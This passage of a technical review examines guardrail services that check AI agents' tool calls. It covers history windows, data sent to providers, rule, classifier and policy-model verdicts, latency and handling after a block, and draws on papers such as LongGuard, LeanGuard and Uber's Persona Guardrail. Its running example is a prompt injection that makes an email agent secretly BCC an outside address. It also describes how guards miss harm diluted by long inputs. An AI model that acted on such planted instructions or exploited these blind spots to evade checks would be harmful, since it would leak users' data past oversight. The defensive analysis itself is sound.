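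*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that operate a phone by tapping the screen. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send money to a number given in a WhatsApp message. The agent reads the number at step 2, selects the wrong recipient at step 6 and confirms the transfer at step 9. A guard that remembers only the last three steps can't compare the recipient with the number. If it blocked every transfer it couldn't verify, it would also stop legitimate ones.

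To solve this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small guard model that rewrites a short set of notes at each step and carries them to the next. One part of the notes records what the user authorised, including details the agent looked up on the user's behalf. Another records instructions that appeared on the screen and actions that conflict with the authorisation, so that planted text isn't recorded as the user's wishes. A third lists completed operations, which the guard needs to detect that the agent is about to repeat a payment.

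On the paper's own benchmark of 210 harmful task records and 210 harmless counterparts, the trained model stopped 76.2 percent of violations, compared with 64.5 percent for the same underlying model with only a prompt. Interventions that came too early fell from 58.6 to 5.2 percent. However, the training taught the model much more than note-taking, so these figures do not show how much the notes contributed.

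An external service could keep similar notes under a conversation identifier. A calling system could get part of the benefit more simply by always sending the user's messages and applying the window only to everything else. That would handle both email examples above, because the request and the restriction were in user messages.

### Experiments on longer inputs

Only a few published experiments test how longer inputs affect guard models. Most of them use harmful text in chats, and few cover tool calls, so they give only indirect evidence about how much history an agent should send.

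The broadest test of how input length affects guardrails is *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026). It hid short safe and unsafe passages from 17 existing benchmarks in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. It tested 15 guardrails, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. The extra text mainly caused guardrails to miss unsafe passages. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of unsafe passages they caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe passages they correctly allowed fell by only 1.3 points.

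As the input grew longer, the share of unsafe passages that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught fell from 84 to 69 percent, while WildGuard's share fell from 86 percent to almost zero. WildGuard's drop was partly a formatting failure, because about 40 percent of its answers at the longest input length could not be read as a verdict and were counted as wrong.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues also filled the space with copies of the unsafe passage instead of harmless text. Detection fell from 85 to 68 percent with the copies and from 76 to 25 percent with the harmless text. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, meaning the unsafe part made up a smaller share of the input. Real chat conversations, which are closer to an agent's history than the Wikipedia articles used as harmless text, had a similar effect. In a test of six guardrails with chat filler, detection fell from 69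 to 27 percent.

Shortening the input improves detection only if the unsafe passage is kept. When Chen and colleagues kept only that passage, average detection rose from 48 to 70 percent, but when they kept the same amount of randomly chosen filler instead, it fell to 24 percent. Sending only the most recent messages can therefore raise or lower detection, depending on where the unsafe passage is.

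The most effective remedy tested was to split a long input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each chunk separately and flag the whole input if any chunk failed. The software checks the whole input first, and checks the chunks only if it finds nothing. On the main benchmark, this raised a combined score for misses and false alarms from 65 to 82 out of 100. It takes more computation, because text that passes the first check may go through the model again in pieces. It also works less well for tool calls than for harmful text, because the user's restriction may be in one chunk and the forbidden email in another, so that neither chunk looks wrong on its own.

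An earlier experiment found a weaker effect of length. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) took 6,795 harmful questions and added five harmless Wikipedia documents to each, as an application that looks up reference material would. Across five guardrail models, the verdict on the question changed in 10.9 percent of cases on average, and 72 percent of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. The verdict on a model's answer changed in 8.4 percent of cases. Most of the changes occurred with just one document, and using ten added few more. The paper concludes that length is unlikely to be the main cause.

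This seems to contradict *LongGuard*, but part of the difference may come from how the results were measured. She et al. counted changes for the better and for the worse together, so the total can stay level while the guardrail gets worse. Between one document and ten, the share of changes that were for the worse rose from 55 to 95 percent for Llama Guard 4 and from 50 to 75 percent for Llama Guard 3. Both experiments support the view that harmless text can cause a guard model to miss a harmful request, but it remains uncertain how quickly the problem grows as more text is added.

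Kim tested a drastic way to shorten the history. He trained three guard models either on full conversations or on lists of the user's messages, without the assistant's replies, and tested them on a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns. The lists reduced the average input from about 3,100 tokens to about 175. With the best list format for each model, the share of attacks detected changed as follows:

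| Model | Full conversation | User messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.5% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% |

The gain for Qwen3Guard depended on how the messages were formatted. It detected 93.8 percent of attacks when each message began with a hyphen, but 33.6 percent when the messages were numbered, even though the content was the same and the length almost identical. Kim's main comparison also reports only detected attacks, so it doesn't show whether the better version blocked more harmless conversations. A provider that changes the format of its history should therefore test the change as carefully as it would a new model.

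A check on tool calls needs more than the user's messages, because the proposed call is itself part of the assistant's output. The agent could leave out only the assistant's earlier chat replies, but a user message such as "yes, go ahead" means little without the assistant's question.

Another option is to compress the history. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on a benchmark of long conversations. MAGE updates a fixed-size running memory at each step, and its score fell from 78 to 55 percent as the context grew. The paper's own method, also called TRACE, compresses the whole record at once and gives the guard model both the compressed version and the original. Its score fell from 79 to 76 percent. Hong and colleagues suggest that a running memory can overwrite an early clue before its importance is clear. If so, the notes in *MobileGrail* could have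 the same problem. But TRACE still has to process the entire record, so a long history still adds computation, and the comparison comes from TRACE's own developers.

Some test data can also make a guard look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues examined a version of CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, in which every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one. A program that only counted turns would get a perfect score. They therefore built a test set in which harmful and harmless conversations all have eight turns. Guard models that read the full transcript scored almost perfectly on these artificial conversations. On attacks written by people, compared with harmless conversations of the same length, a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models therefore differ greatly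 in how well they read a whole conversation, and a customer can't infer this ability from the window size a service accepts.

### What leaves the company

Every check sends some of the agent's work to the provider. According to Zenity, Copilot Studio sends it the user's recent prompt and chat history, the outputs of earlier tools, the proposed call with its inputs and the planner's reasoning, and identifiers for the agent, user and organisation. In John Doe's case, this includes his name and email address, although he is a customer who may never have used the agent. If the lookup tool returned his whole record, the provider could receive that too.

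An administrator must first tick a box that allows Copilot Studio to share data with a "threat detection partner". This choice applies to everyone who uses the agents in that environment.

Copilot Studio's request identifies the user by a code from the company's directory. The provider can't read a name from the code, but the company can match it to a person. LiteLLM's request can reveal more, because it has fields for the user's email address, team and organisation. LiteLLM also sends the names of the original request's technical headers, but it includes the values only for headers on an approved list. It replaces the other values with the word "present", so the provider learns only that those headers existed.

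The provider may also receive more than it uses. For example, CrowdStrike's service does not analyse the conversation that Copilot Studio sends it, so sending the history creates a privacy risk for the customer without improving the verdict.

The choice of window also affects how many copies of a message the provider receives. In a 30-step task, the calling system sends the first message 30 times if it includes the whole history at every step, and five times if it uses a five-step window. A provider that logs complete requests would have to find every copy if the customer asked it to delete the message.

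How long the provider keeps the data is often hard to establish. Microsoft's interface has no field for setting a retention period or requesting deletion, and Zenity's setup guide doesn't give a period, so customers have to settle this in the contract. Zenity offers separate addresses in the EU and the United States, which may help a company that has to keep data in one region. NVIDIA says the NeMo Guardrails server stores threads indefinitely, with no automatic cleanup. A customer can run that server and its database itself, but then has to delete old conversations on its own schedule.

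Removing sensitive details before the check would reduce the exposure, but much of what vendors call masking happens afterwards. Lakera can return the position of a social security number so that the application can mask it, and LiteLLM lets a service return a version of the text with the number replaced. Both features hide the number from whoever receives the text next, but the guardrail provider has already received the original.

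To keep such details from the provider, the calling system has to remove them itself. The pattern-searching check described earlier does similar work in less than a millisecond. But the sensitive details are often the ones the service needs. If the software replaced both addresses in John Doe's email with "address", the service could no longer detect that one was at evil.com. Replacing only the part before the @ sign, and always using the same substitute for the same person, would hide the names but leave the domains and the number of recipients visible.

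Copilot Studio customers have less control, because the platform assembles the request. A company could route the request through its own small service, which would remove details and pass the rest to a provider, but the service and the provider together would have to finish within Copilot Studio's one-second limit.

A company that doesn't want to send its data out can run the guardrail service on its own machines. Zhang and colleagues use a model small enough to run on a phone, so no screen leaves the device. They chose this because a guard in the cloud would receive every screen the agent works with, including payments, private messages and medical records. The phone's limited memory also forced them to use a short window.

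## How the service reaches a verdict, and how fast

A guardrail service can judge a proposed tool call in three main ways. It can apply fixed rules to the tool's name and arguments, run a trained classifier that outputs a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", or have a language model compare the call with a written policy. Simple rules take less than a millisecond but ignore what the user wanted. A language model can take the user's request into account, but it may take several seconds if it writes out its reasoning first. A service can also combine methods, for example by running the rules first and calling a model only when no rule applies.

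### Fixed rules

A rule engine could check John Doe's email as follows:

1. It finds the rules for the email tool by the tool's name.
2. It takes the addresses from the "to" and BCC fields and extracts their domains, foobar.com and evil.com.
3. It compares each domain with a list that an administrator has approved.
4. It finds foobar.com on the list but not evil.com, so it returns "block" with the name of the rule.

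The same call always gets the same verdict, and an administrator can trace a block to a single rule. But the verdict depends on which domains are on the list. If the attacker used an address at a webmail provider that many customers also use, the email would pass. If the user had asked the agent to copy in an outside lawyer whose domain wasn't on the list, the engine would block a legitimate email. The rule doesn't use the user's message, so it can't distinguish an email the user asked for from one the attacker caused.

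*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a rule engine for agents that run on a developer's own computer. The engine sits between the agent and its tools and applies rules about file paths, commands and network destinations. Each rule allows the call, denies it or asks the user. Aravind tested it on a Mac with 14 tool calls, including attempts to read passwords, delete files and change a database. Decisions took 0.198 milliseconds on average and 0.745 milliseconds at most. The average is close to the 0.24 milliseconds for the built-in pattern search described earlier, and neither figure includes network time.

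AgentWall made the expected decision in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other, the agent proposed "rm -rf /tmp/test", which deletes a temporary folder. AgentWall blocked it instead of asking the user, because a rule against deleting the whole disk matched any command starting with "rm -rf /". Aravind describes this as imprecise rather than unsafe, which is fair for this command. But a command that deletes the whole disk and is spelled slightly differently would not match that rule. The test used only 14 calls, which the developer chose himself, so it can't show how often this happens.

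### Rules that use records and earlier events

Some rules need more information than the call contains. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a rule engine that also consults the application's database and a log of earlier events. They wrote it in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them, and proved that its decisions match the formal meaning of its rules.

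A LeanGuard policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. The engine allows a call only if all four of these conditions are true:

- At least one permit covers the call.
- Every requirement that applies to the call holds.
- No prohibition applies to it.
- The engine can evaluate all the relevant rules without an error.

Because of the last condition, missing data can never authorise a call. Rules can also refer to the past, requiring that something was true at the previous relevant event, happened at least once before, or has stayed true since some earlier event. For example, a shop could forbid an agent to change an order until it has looked up the order's status.

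For John Doe's email, a requirement could be that the user has confirmed this exact email, with all its recipients, on a screen the application controls. The engine would block the version with the hidden recipient because it has no such confirmation. A planted note that the user had already agreed wouldn't change the verdict, because LeanGuard doesn't accept text in tool results as evidence.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five of Alibaba's open Qwen models on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark with simulated customers. They wrote 45 rules for the agents' 43 tools by having people correct a language model's drafts. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed the database. With LeanGuard they carried out none, but the design guarantees this result because the same rules define violations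 and block them.

The test on DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, is more informative because DTap has its own definition of a successful attack. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks (those made by the user) from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, and that of indirect attacks (those hidden in material the agent reads) from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. However, the agents in this test were allowed to read data but not change it, so the share of harmless tasks they completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because few of the harmless ones involved changing data. On these tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75 percent.

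LeanGuard can't judge the meaning of ordinary text. Some attacks in the customer service and travel tasks needed no tool call, because the harm was in the agent's answer, such as a false statement about company policy. These attacks succeeded 41.0 percent of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2 percent with it.

The main speed Sankar and colleagues report, a median of 2 milliseconds, is the time taken to search for a corrected version of a blocked call. They ran that search after the tests had finished, so the figure doesn't measure how long an agent would wait for a verdict.

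### A trained classifier

A classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled. It would handle John Doe's email in three steps:

1. The service writes the request out as text, including the user's message and the proposed call, in the format used for training.
2. The classifier processes the text and calculates a score for each label.
3. The service compares the score for "unsafe" with a threshold and returns "allow" or "block".

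A classifier's verdict depends on its training examples. Llama Guard was trained to recognise harmful text, and this email contains none. A classifier trained on tool calls, such as the one in *ToolSafe*, may flag an unexplained extra recipient, even at a domain that no administrator has listed. But a label alone doesn't explain the decision, and a classifier with fixed categories can't apply a new company rule without retraining.

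*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Uber, the ride-hailing company. A classifier trained on examples of what each agent should and shouldn't handle worked well for those agents, but less well for new ones and for existing agents whose permitted tasks had changed.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, found a similar weakness in classifiers with fixed categories. They tested several guard models on records of web agents that may have broken a stated policy, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with misses and false alarms. ShieldGemma scored 34.7 and Llama Guard 3 scored 59.5. DynaGuard, which is at most half their size and receives the policy with each request, scored 77.0.

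Uber also tried a simpler method that turns each message into a list of numbers and compares it with stored examples of allowed and blocked messages. This was the fastest of the four designs Uber considered, but Pal and colleagues rated its accuracy low. It also worked poorly on new kinds of request, and each agent needed its own set of examples. A combined design used the comparison for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Pal and colleagues rated its accuracy high but decided against maintaining two systems.

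### A language model with a written policy

A language model can receive the rules as ordinary text along with each request. Suppose a company's policy has three rules, and rule 2 is "Send customer email only to people the user has named". Following the order that Li and colleagues use in their guard model, the check would go like this:

1. The service combines the policy, the conversation and the proposed call into one prompt.
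2. The model works out what the user wants, which is to email one customer, John Doe.
3. It picks out the relevant rules. Rule 2 applies, and nobody has mentioned the address at evil.com.
4. It outputs a short verdict, "unsafe, policy 2".

This method can handle the lawyer case, because the model can find the user's request to copy the lawyer in. An administrator can change the policy by editing a sentence. But the model can only use what is in the prompt, so it can't confirm that customer@foobar.com belongs to John Doe unless it is given the customer's record. It may also be misled by the same planted instructions that misled the agent.

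The model may not follow the policy either. Li and colleagues took examples that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and asked for a new verdict, which should have been "safe". They report how often the verdict correctly changed:

| Model | Verdicts that correctly changed to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 64% |
| The same model with written reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B, trained to follow supplied policies | 36% |

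The specialised guard did worst. Li and colleagues conclude that its verdicts depended partly on general notions of what is unsafe and on the position of rules in the list. When they reordered the rules without changing their content, its accuracy fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent. The service may therefore still enforce a rule that a customer has deleted. Repeating the deletion test with the customer's own policy would show whether this happens.

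### Compressing the reasoning

Written reasoning helped in both of these tests, but it is slow. Li and colleagues designed their own model, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), to keep most of the benefit in less time. A language model normally reasons by generating words, each of which becomes input for the next step. LPG instead feeds the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, directly back in as the next input. It does this four times for the user's intent and six times for the policy, then writes a verdict with the number of any broken rule.

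To train LPG, Li and colleagues gave a larger model about 40,000 examples with the correct verdicts and had it write out the reasoning for each. They then trained LPG so that its internal state just before the verdict resembled the state produced by the full written reasoning. Without this part of the training, accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points.

They timed the models on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, with one request at a time and no network. The table gives averages over two benchmarks:

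| Model | Before the verdict | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | No reasoning | 232 ms | 70.2% |
| LPG-4B | Ten compressed steps | 748 ms | 84.5% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Written reasoning | 4,021 ms | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Written reasoning | 8,383 ms | 71.1% |

LPG's lead in accuracy comes mostly from the GuardSet-X benchmark, where it scored 96.9 percent. LPG's training data included other examples from the same collection. The second benchmark is harder, with an average of 13.8 rules per example, some reordered and some deleted. LPG scored 72.2 percent on it, and the larger DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8 percent.

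On the harder benchmark, LPG scored 68.1 percent with no reasoning steps and 72.2 percent with ten compressed steps, which took 871 milliseconds. Full written reasoning scored about one point more but took almost five times as long. The compressed steps therefore recovered most of the benefit, but nobody can read them afterwards to find out why the model reached its verdict, so an auditor has only the rule number.

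### Uber's Persona Guardrail

Uber chose a design that falls between a classifier and a reasoning model. A general language model receives a written description of what the agent may do, but answers with a single token, allow or block. Pal and colleagues wanted at least 90 percent of these calls to take less than 100 milliseconds, so that users wouldn't notice the check.

They first tried models hosted by other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay from the network and from the hosts' own systems meant that these models did not consistently meet the target. Pal and colleagues give no figures for them. They then compared five open models that Uber could run itself, using requests to one of its agents:

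| Model | Legitimate requests approved (three test sets) | Out-of-scope requests approved | Attacks approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |

Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B because it approved almost all legitimate requests and had a median time below 100 milliseconds. The model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it was faster than the 8-billion-parameter model.

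It also approved 15 percent of attacks, more than any other model in the comparison. Qwen3-VL-30B approved 7 percent and handled legitimate requests nearly as well, but took 55 milliseconds longer. Uber therefore gave up some security to meet its latency target, at least on this test.

#### What the list of allowed requests adds

Pal and colleagues also tested how much the model needs to know about the agent's job. They built a benchmark of 2,180 messages for four imaginary agents, which handle office email, team chat, banking and travel. The main comparison used 2,000 of them and left out 180 that combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one. About half of the 2,000 were legitimate, and the rest were attacks or requests outside the agent's job. Each version of the guardrail received a different description of the job:

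| Information supplied to the model | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed requests and responses | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden ones only | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Revised allowed list plus forbidden list | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The allowed list mainly helped with requests outside the agent's job, such as asking the banking agent to book a flight. The guardrail caught 57.3 percent of these with the general description and 93.5 percent with the revised list. For attacks, the share rose only from 92.6 to 97.0 percent. A list of forbidden requests can't cover everything an agent isn't meant to do, and used alone it caught only 14.5 percent of out-of-scope requests.

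Uber revised the list after studying errors on this same benchmark, which could have inflated the result. Pal and colleagues therefore repeated the revision using one half of the data and tested the list on the other half. Accuracy was 96.0 percent, about the same as in the main test. However, most of the messages came from a language model or from templates. For live traffic, Uber reports a false-block rate below 1 percent and a miss rate below 2 percent, but doesn't say how many cases it checked.

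#### The actions between request and response

Persona Guardrail checks the user's request before the agent starts and the final response before the user receives it. It doesn't check the tool calls in between. In John Doe's case, it would check a request to email the customer and later a response such as "I've emailed John Doe". Both are harmless, but the agent would have sent the hidden copy between the two checks.

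Pal and colleagues state this limit and exclude attacks through tool results from their tests. They plan to add checks on tool calls. For now, Uber's results show how quickly a model can judge a short message against a description of an agent's job. A tool call is often harder to judge, because the verdict can depend on the call's arguments and on everything the user has said.

### Why a one-token answer is fast

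A language model can process many of the prompt's tokens at the same time, but it generates its answer one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. A guard that writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict needs about 300 passes. Uber's guard needs to generate only one token, so it spends almost all of its time processing the prompt.

Uber also shortens that part. Every prompt begins with the same instructions and policy text, which make up about 93 percent of the input tokens. The server processes this shared text once, stores the intermediate results and reuses them for later requests. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the model then processes only about 70 new ones. The shared text has to come first because the stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it.

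This works well because Uber's prompts are short. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 85.7 percent had fewer than 1,000 tokens. Uber rejects prompts above 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1 percent, before they reach the model. A check on a tool call with a long history would save much less. If 930 tokens of shared policy came before 5,000 tokens of conversation, the policy would be only 16 percent of the prompt, and the prompt would exceed Uber's limit. A service could also store the results for the conversation and reuse them at the next step, as long as the calling system resent the earlier messages unchanged.

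With this setup on a single chip, Uber measured the following times at loads from 5 to 50 requests per second:

| Percentile | Time per model call |
|---|---|
| P50 | 19 to 25 ms |
| P90 | 57 to 61 ms |
| P99 | 77 to 104 ms |

The P99 reached 100 milliseconds at 30 requests per second. The P90 stayed within Uber's target throughout.

These times are much lower than the 95-millisecond median for the same model in Uber's comparison of five models. Pal and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower figures cover only the model call, without the network or the application, and the earlier figure may have included more. Uber had also rebuilt its serving system, but Pal and colleagues credit that with a reduction of about 30 percent, which would bring 95 milliseconds down to about 67, not 25. The two tests probably also differed in what they timed or in their prompts. An engineer planning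 a similar check would need to allow more than 25 milliseconds for the whole check.

### Rules, classifiers and reasoning on the same tasks

Timings from different papers are hard to compare because the hardware and inputs differ. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails under the same conditions. Their agent used GPT-4o to plan and controlled a simulated household robot. They measured each guardrail's processing time on safe tasks, excluding planning and simulation. They also gave the agent dangerous instructions, such as starting a fire, in five disguised forms. Without a guardrail, 47.7 percent of these attacks led to the harmful result.

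| Guardrail | How it decides | Time per task | Attacks that led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | One call to a specially trained model | 0.12–0.60 s | 19.6–34.1% |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts rules to the scene | 7.59 s | 23.9% |
| MADRA | Several model calls debate the instruction | 9.72 s | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every action | 22.81 s | 5.8% |

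The times are for a whole task, so RoboSafe's 22.81 seconds covers many checks. The trained models check either the instruction or the finished plan, so their times are close to the time for one check. A "rule-based" product isn't necessarily fast. RoboGuard and RoboSafe express their safety conditions as formal rules, but they use a language model to prepare or apply them. A customer comparing products should ask how many model calls each check involves.

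Extra computing time doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The slowest guardrail prevented the most harm, but it is almost useless in practice because it also blocked 91 percent of safe instructions, compared with 3.4 percent for AgentSpec. RoboGuard took at least twelve times as long as any of the trained models and still let more attacks cause harm than some versions of those models did.

The input can affect the verdict as much as the method does. Wang and colleagues found that both trained models missed more attacks when given a camera image along with the text. When Llama Guard checked the instruction, adding the image raised its miss rate from 40.0 to 54.5 percent. They suggest that ordinary household objects in the picture diluted the signs of an attack, much as harmless text did in the experiments on long inputs.

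These tests involve camera-equipped robots rather than office agents. The ranking by processing time should still apply to office agents, because processing time depends mainly on how many times the guardrail calls a model and how much the model writes. The error rates are less likely to carry over.

### Commercial services over a network

None of these papers measures the response time of a commercial guardrail service such as Lakera's or CrowdStrike's. The closest evidence from a customer is Uber's finding that models hosted by other companies did not reliably answer within 100 milliseconds. Uber had instructed general models to act as guards, and a specialised service may be faster. Still, a service run by another company adds a similar trip over the network, however it reaches its verdict.

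Copilot Studio allows one second, ten times Uber's target. Fixed rules leave nearly all of that second for the network. A trained model that takes 0.12 to 0.60 seconds should usually fit. LPG averages 748 milliseconds, which leaves about a quarter of a second for everything else, and its slower checks could miss the limit. A model that writes out its reasoning for four to eight seconds would not fit.

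A vendor's latency figure may cover only the time on its own servers, as Uber's 19 to 25 milliseconds does. To learn how long an agent will wait, a customer has to time the full round trip from the calling system, using requests as long as those the agent will send.

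## What the service answers and what the agent does with it

A verdict that arrives in time is useful only if the calling system can act on it. Some response formats hold a single true or false, while others hold a list of findings with advice for the agent. This table starts with the least informative format:

| Format | What the service returns | What the calling system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud APIM | True or false | Pass or deny the message |
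| Microsoft's Copilot Studio | Block or don't block, with an optional reason code, reason and diagnostics | Run the tool or not, and log the reason |
| agentgateway | Pass, mask or reject | Forward the text, replace parts of it, or refuse it |
| LiteLLM | NONE, BLOCKED with a reason, or GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED with rewritten text or images | Forward the content, return an error, or forward the new version |
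| Lakera | A flag and, on request, a list of detections, each tied to a message or tool call | Whatever the developer has programmed |

A detailed answer gives the calling system more options than a short one, though it is no more likely to be right. It can also make it harder for a customer to change providers. In Copilot Studio, each provider chooses its own reason codes, so a company that sorts its alerts by code has to redo that work when it switches.

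### The John Doe email in two formats

Microsoft's sample answer to John Doe's email uses every field in the Copilot Studio format. Lakera hasn't published an answer to this email, but its answer to the similar export of customer records shows what one would probably contain:

| | Microsoft's sample answer | Likely answer in Lakera's format |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Block | Flagged |
| Location | The BCC field and the evil.com address | Message 5, counting from zero, and its first tool call |
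| Code | 112 | "information_leakage" |
| Reason | The BCC field contains a noncompliant address | The tool can send data to untrusted destinations, and the call doesn't seem to be part of the task |
| Advice for the agent | No field for this | Avoid sending data outside, or ask the user to confirm the destination |
| Advice for the developer | No field for this | Have a user message request the action explicitly, or turn the detector off for agents with only low-risk tools |

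Microsoft's answer is more precise about what is wrong, but the address appears in the diagnostics, a free-form text field, so a program can't count on finding it there with every provider. Lakera's advice is more useful to the agent but very general. John Doe's own address is also outside the company, so a cautious model might ask the user to confirm the whole email rather than just remove the second recipient.

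### What happens after a block

After a block, the calling system can end the run, skip that call and continue, or ask a person. Microsoft's pages differ on what Copilot Studio does. According to the developer documentation, the agent skips the tool, but according to the setup guide, it stops and notifies the user. The setup guide is more specific, and Palo Alto Networks also describes a notice to the user, so the agent probably stops.

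None of these pages describes a way for the model to receive the reason for a block. Palo Alto Networks says the details go to administrators through audit logs and Microsoft's security tools. A user who asked the agent to copy the company's lawyer on a message might therefore learn that the message was blocked but not that the lawyer's address was the problem.

With a gateway, the application receives a block as an error. LiteLLM raises an error instead of returning the normal response, and agentgateway returns status 403, "Forbidden". The developer has to decide what the agent does next. Applications often resend a request after an error, which makes sense for a network fault but not for a refusal. If the developer hasn't planned for a block, the run may end halfway, for example after the agent has changed a customer's record but before it has told the customer.

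The calling system could also ask a person to decide. The guard model in *SAFETY SENTRY* has a separate "ask" verdict for this, but an ordinary block can serve the same purpose. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, separates the verdict from its enforcement, so the same finding can lead to a refusal, a request for consent or just a log entry. *POLAR* doesn't show which response works best, because its archived results for consent and logging conflict with its published table. Its software recognises consent by matching text patterns. Its developers have not validated this method, particularly for negation in different languages, so it could mistake a "no" for a "yes".

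A confirmation should apply only to the action that the person saw, as in LeanGuard, the rule engine described earlier. Sankar and colleagues also let the agent use each confirmation only once, so it can't send the same email twice on one approval. In their tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and its mistakes produced some false confirmations. A real application would need a screen that records the user's own click.

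### Rewriting the content

A service can also change content before letting it through, usually to hide a sensitive detail. The gateway then has to put each piece of changed text where the original was.

LiteLLM sends the service a list of texts and requires a list of the same length, in the same order, in return. If it sends three texts and the second contains a social security number, the service has to return all three, with the number replaced in the second. If the service returned only the second, LiteLLM would have no way to match it to the original. LiteLLM rejects requests in OpenAI's Responses format when the two lists differ in length, because otherwise it would send the original text with the number still in it.

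The service can instead return complete messages with their roles. LiteLLM again expects one for each message it sent, including unchanged ones. But if the number of messages differs, LiteLLM replaces the entire conversation with the messages the service returned. A service that returned only the message it had edited would delete all the others, possibly including the user's request.

LiteLLM suggests that services could also change a tool call's arguments, but its documented response has no field for tool calls. So when the model proposes John Doe's email, the service has no documented way to remove only the hidden recipient and would have to block the response.

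Removing the recipient would make this email safe, but silently changing a tool call can lead the agent to misinform the user. Suppose the user had asked the agent to copy in the company's lawyer and the service removed the lawyer's address. The email would go out without an error, and the model, with no record of the change, would tell the user that the lawyer had received a copy.

Masking can also damage ordinary text. The agentgateway demonstration service replaces the word "mask" with asterisks, so a user who asks for an explanation of masking gets an answer with the term blanked out.

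Sankar and colleagues tested a more careful way to edit tool calls. For each blocked call, their software searched for a similar one that kept the user's intent and satisfied the policy. They ran it on 1,613 refusals recorded during the customer service tests. Only 252 of these were due to the values of the arguments, which an edit could fix. The others needed something else, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval, and in some cases the agent should not have made a call at all. The software found a permitted version for 88 of the 252, or about 5 percent of all the refusals. Most of those edits sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the edited calls, so the test doesn't show whether they would have completed more tasks.

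### When the caller accepts only allow or block

A service may be able to do more than the calling system accepts. CrowdStrike's service, for example, can hide sensitive details. A sample log in Pangea's guide shows the service replacing a social security number in a user's message with a different number in the same format. But Copilot Studio accepts only a decision to allow or block the whole tool call. If a customer uses a redaction rule with Copilot Studio, the service reports the finding and allows the call unchanged.

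Suppose the agent proposes an email containing a customer's social security number, and the administrator has a rule to redact such numbers. Through Copilot Studio, the email would go out with the number still in it, and the administrator would find out from the log. To prevent this, the administrator has to change the rule to "block", which also stops the harmless part of the email. The same rule can therefore protect much less in one product than in another.

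Advice for the agent can be lost in the same way. A provider could put text like Lakera's guidance into Copilot Studio's reason field, but Microsoft doesn't document any way for that text to reach the model.

### Whether to tell the model why

If the agent continues after a block, the calling system has to give the model something in place of the tool's result. In *OSGuard* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, the guardrail returns a short explanation and the agent proposes a different action from the same point. The prompt in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) gives the model the guardrail's feedback and lets it either refuse the task without calling a tool or propose a new call, which the guardrail checks again. The software in *StepGuard* (2026) replaces a blocked call with a message prompting the agent to reflect, but doesn't show the agent the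 guard's reasoning.

The reason given for a block helps the agent only if it fits the case. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example of feedback for a blocked email: the email would leak sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and the agent should not send email to external addresses. If John Doe's agent followed that advice, it would abandon the legitimate email along with the hidden copy. Feedback such as "Remove the second recipient, which the user did not request" would be more helpful.

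#### Evidence that a reason helps

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, compared three ways of refusing a call. In their system, a language model answers five fixed questions about each proposed call, such as whether the user's request justifies the arguments. Fixed rules then turn those answers into a verdict and a reason, which can name an unexpected recipient. They ran 70 prompt injection cases, chosen because they lead to blocks, with one model as the agent:

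| What the agent received | User tasks completed | Tasks completed after a block | Blocked more than once | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reason | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 0% |
| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 0% |
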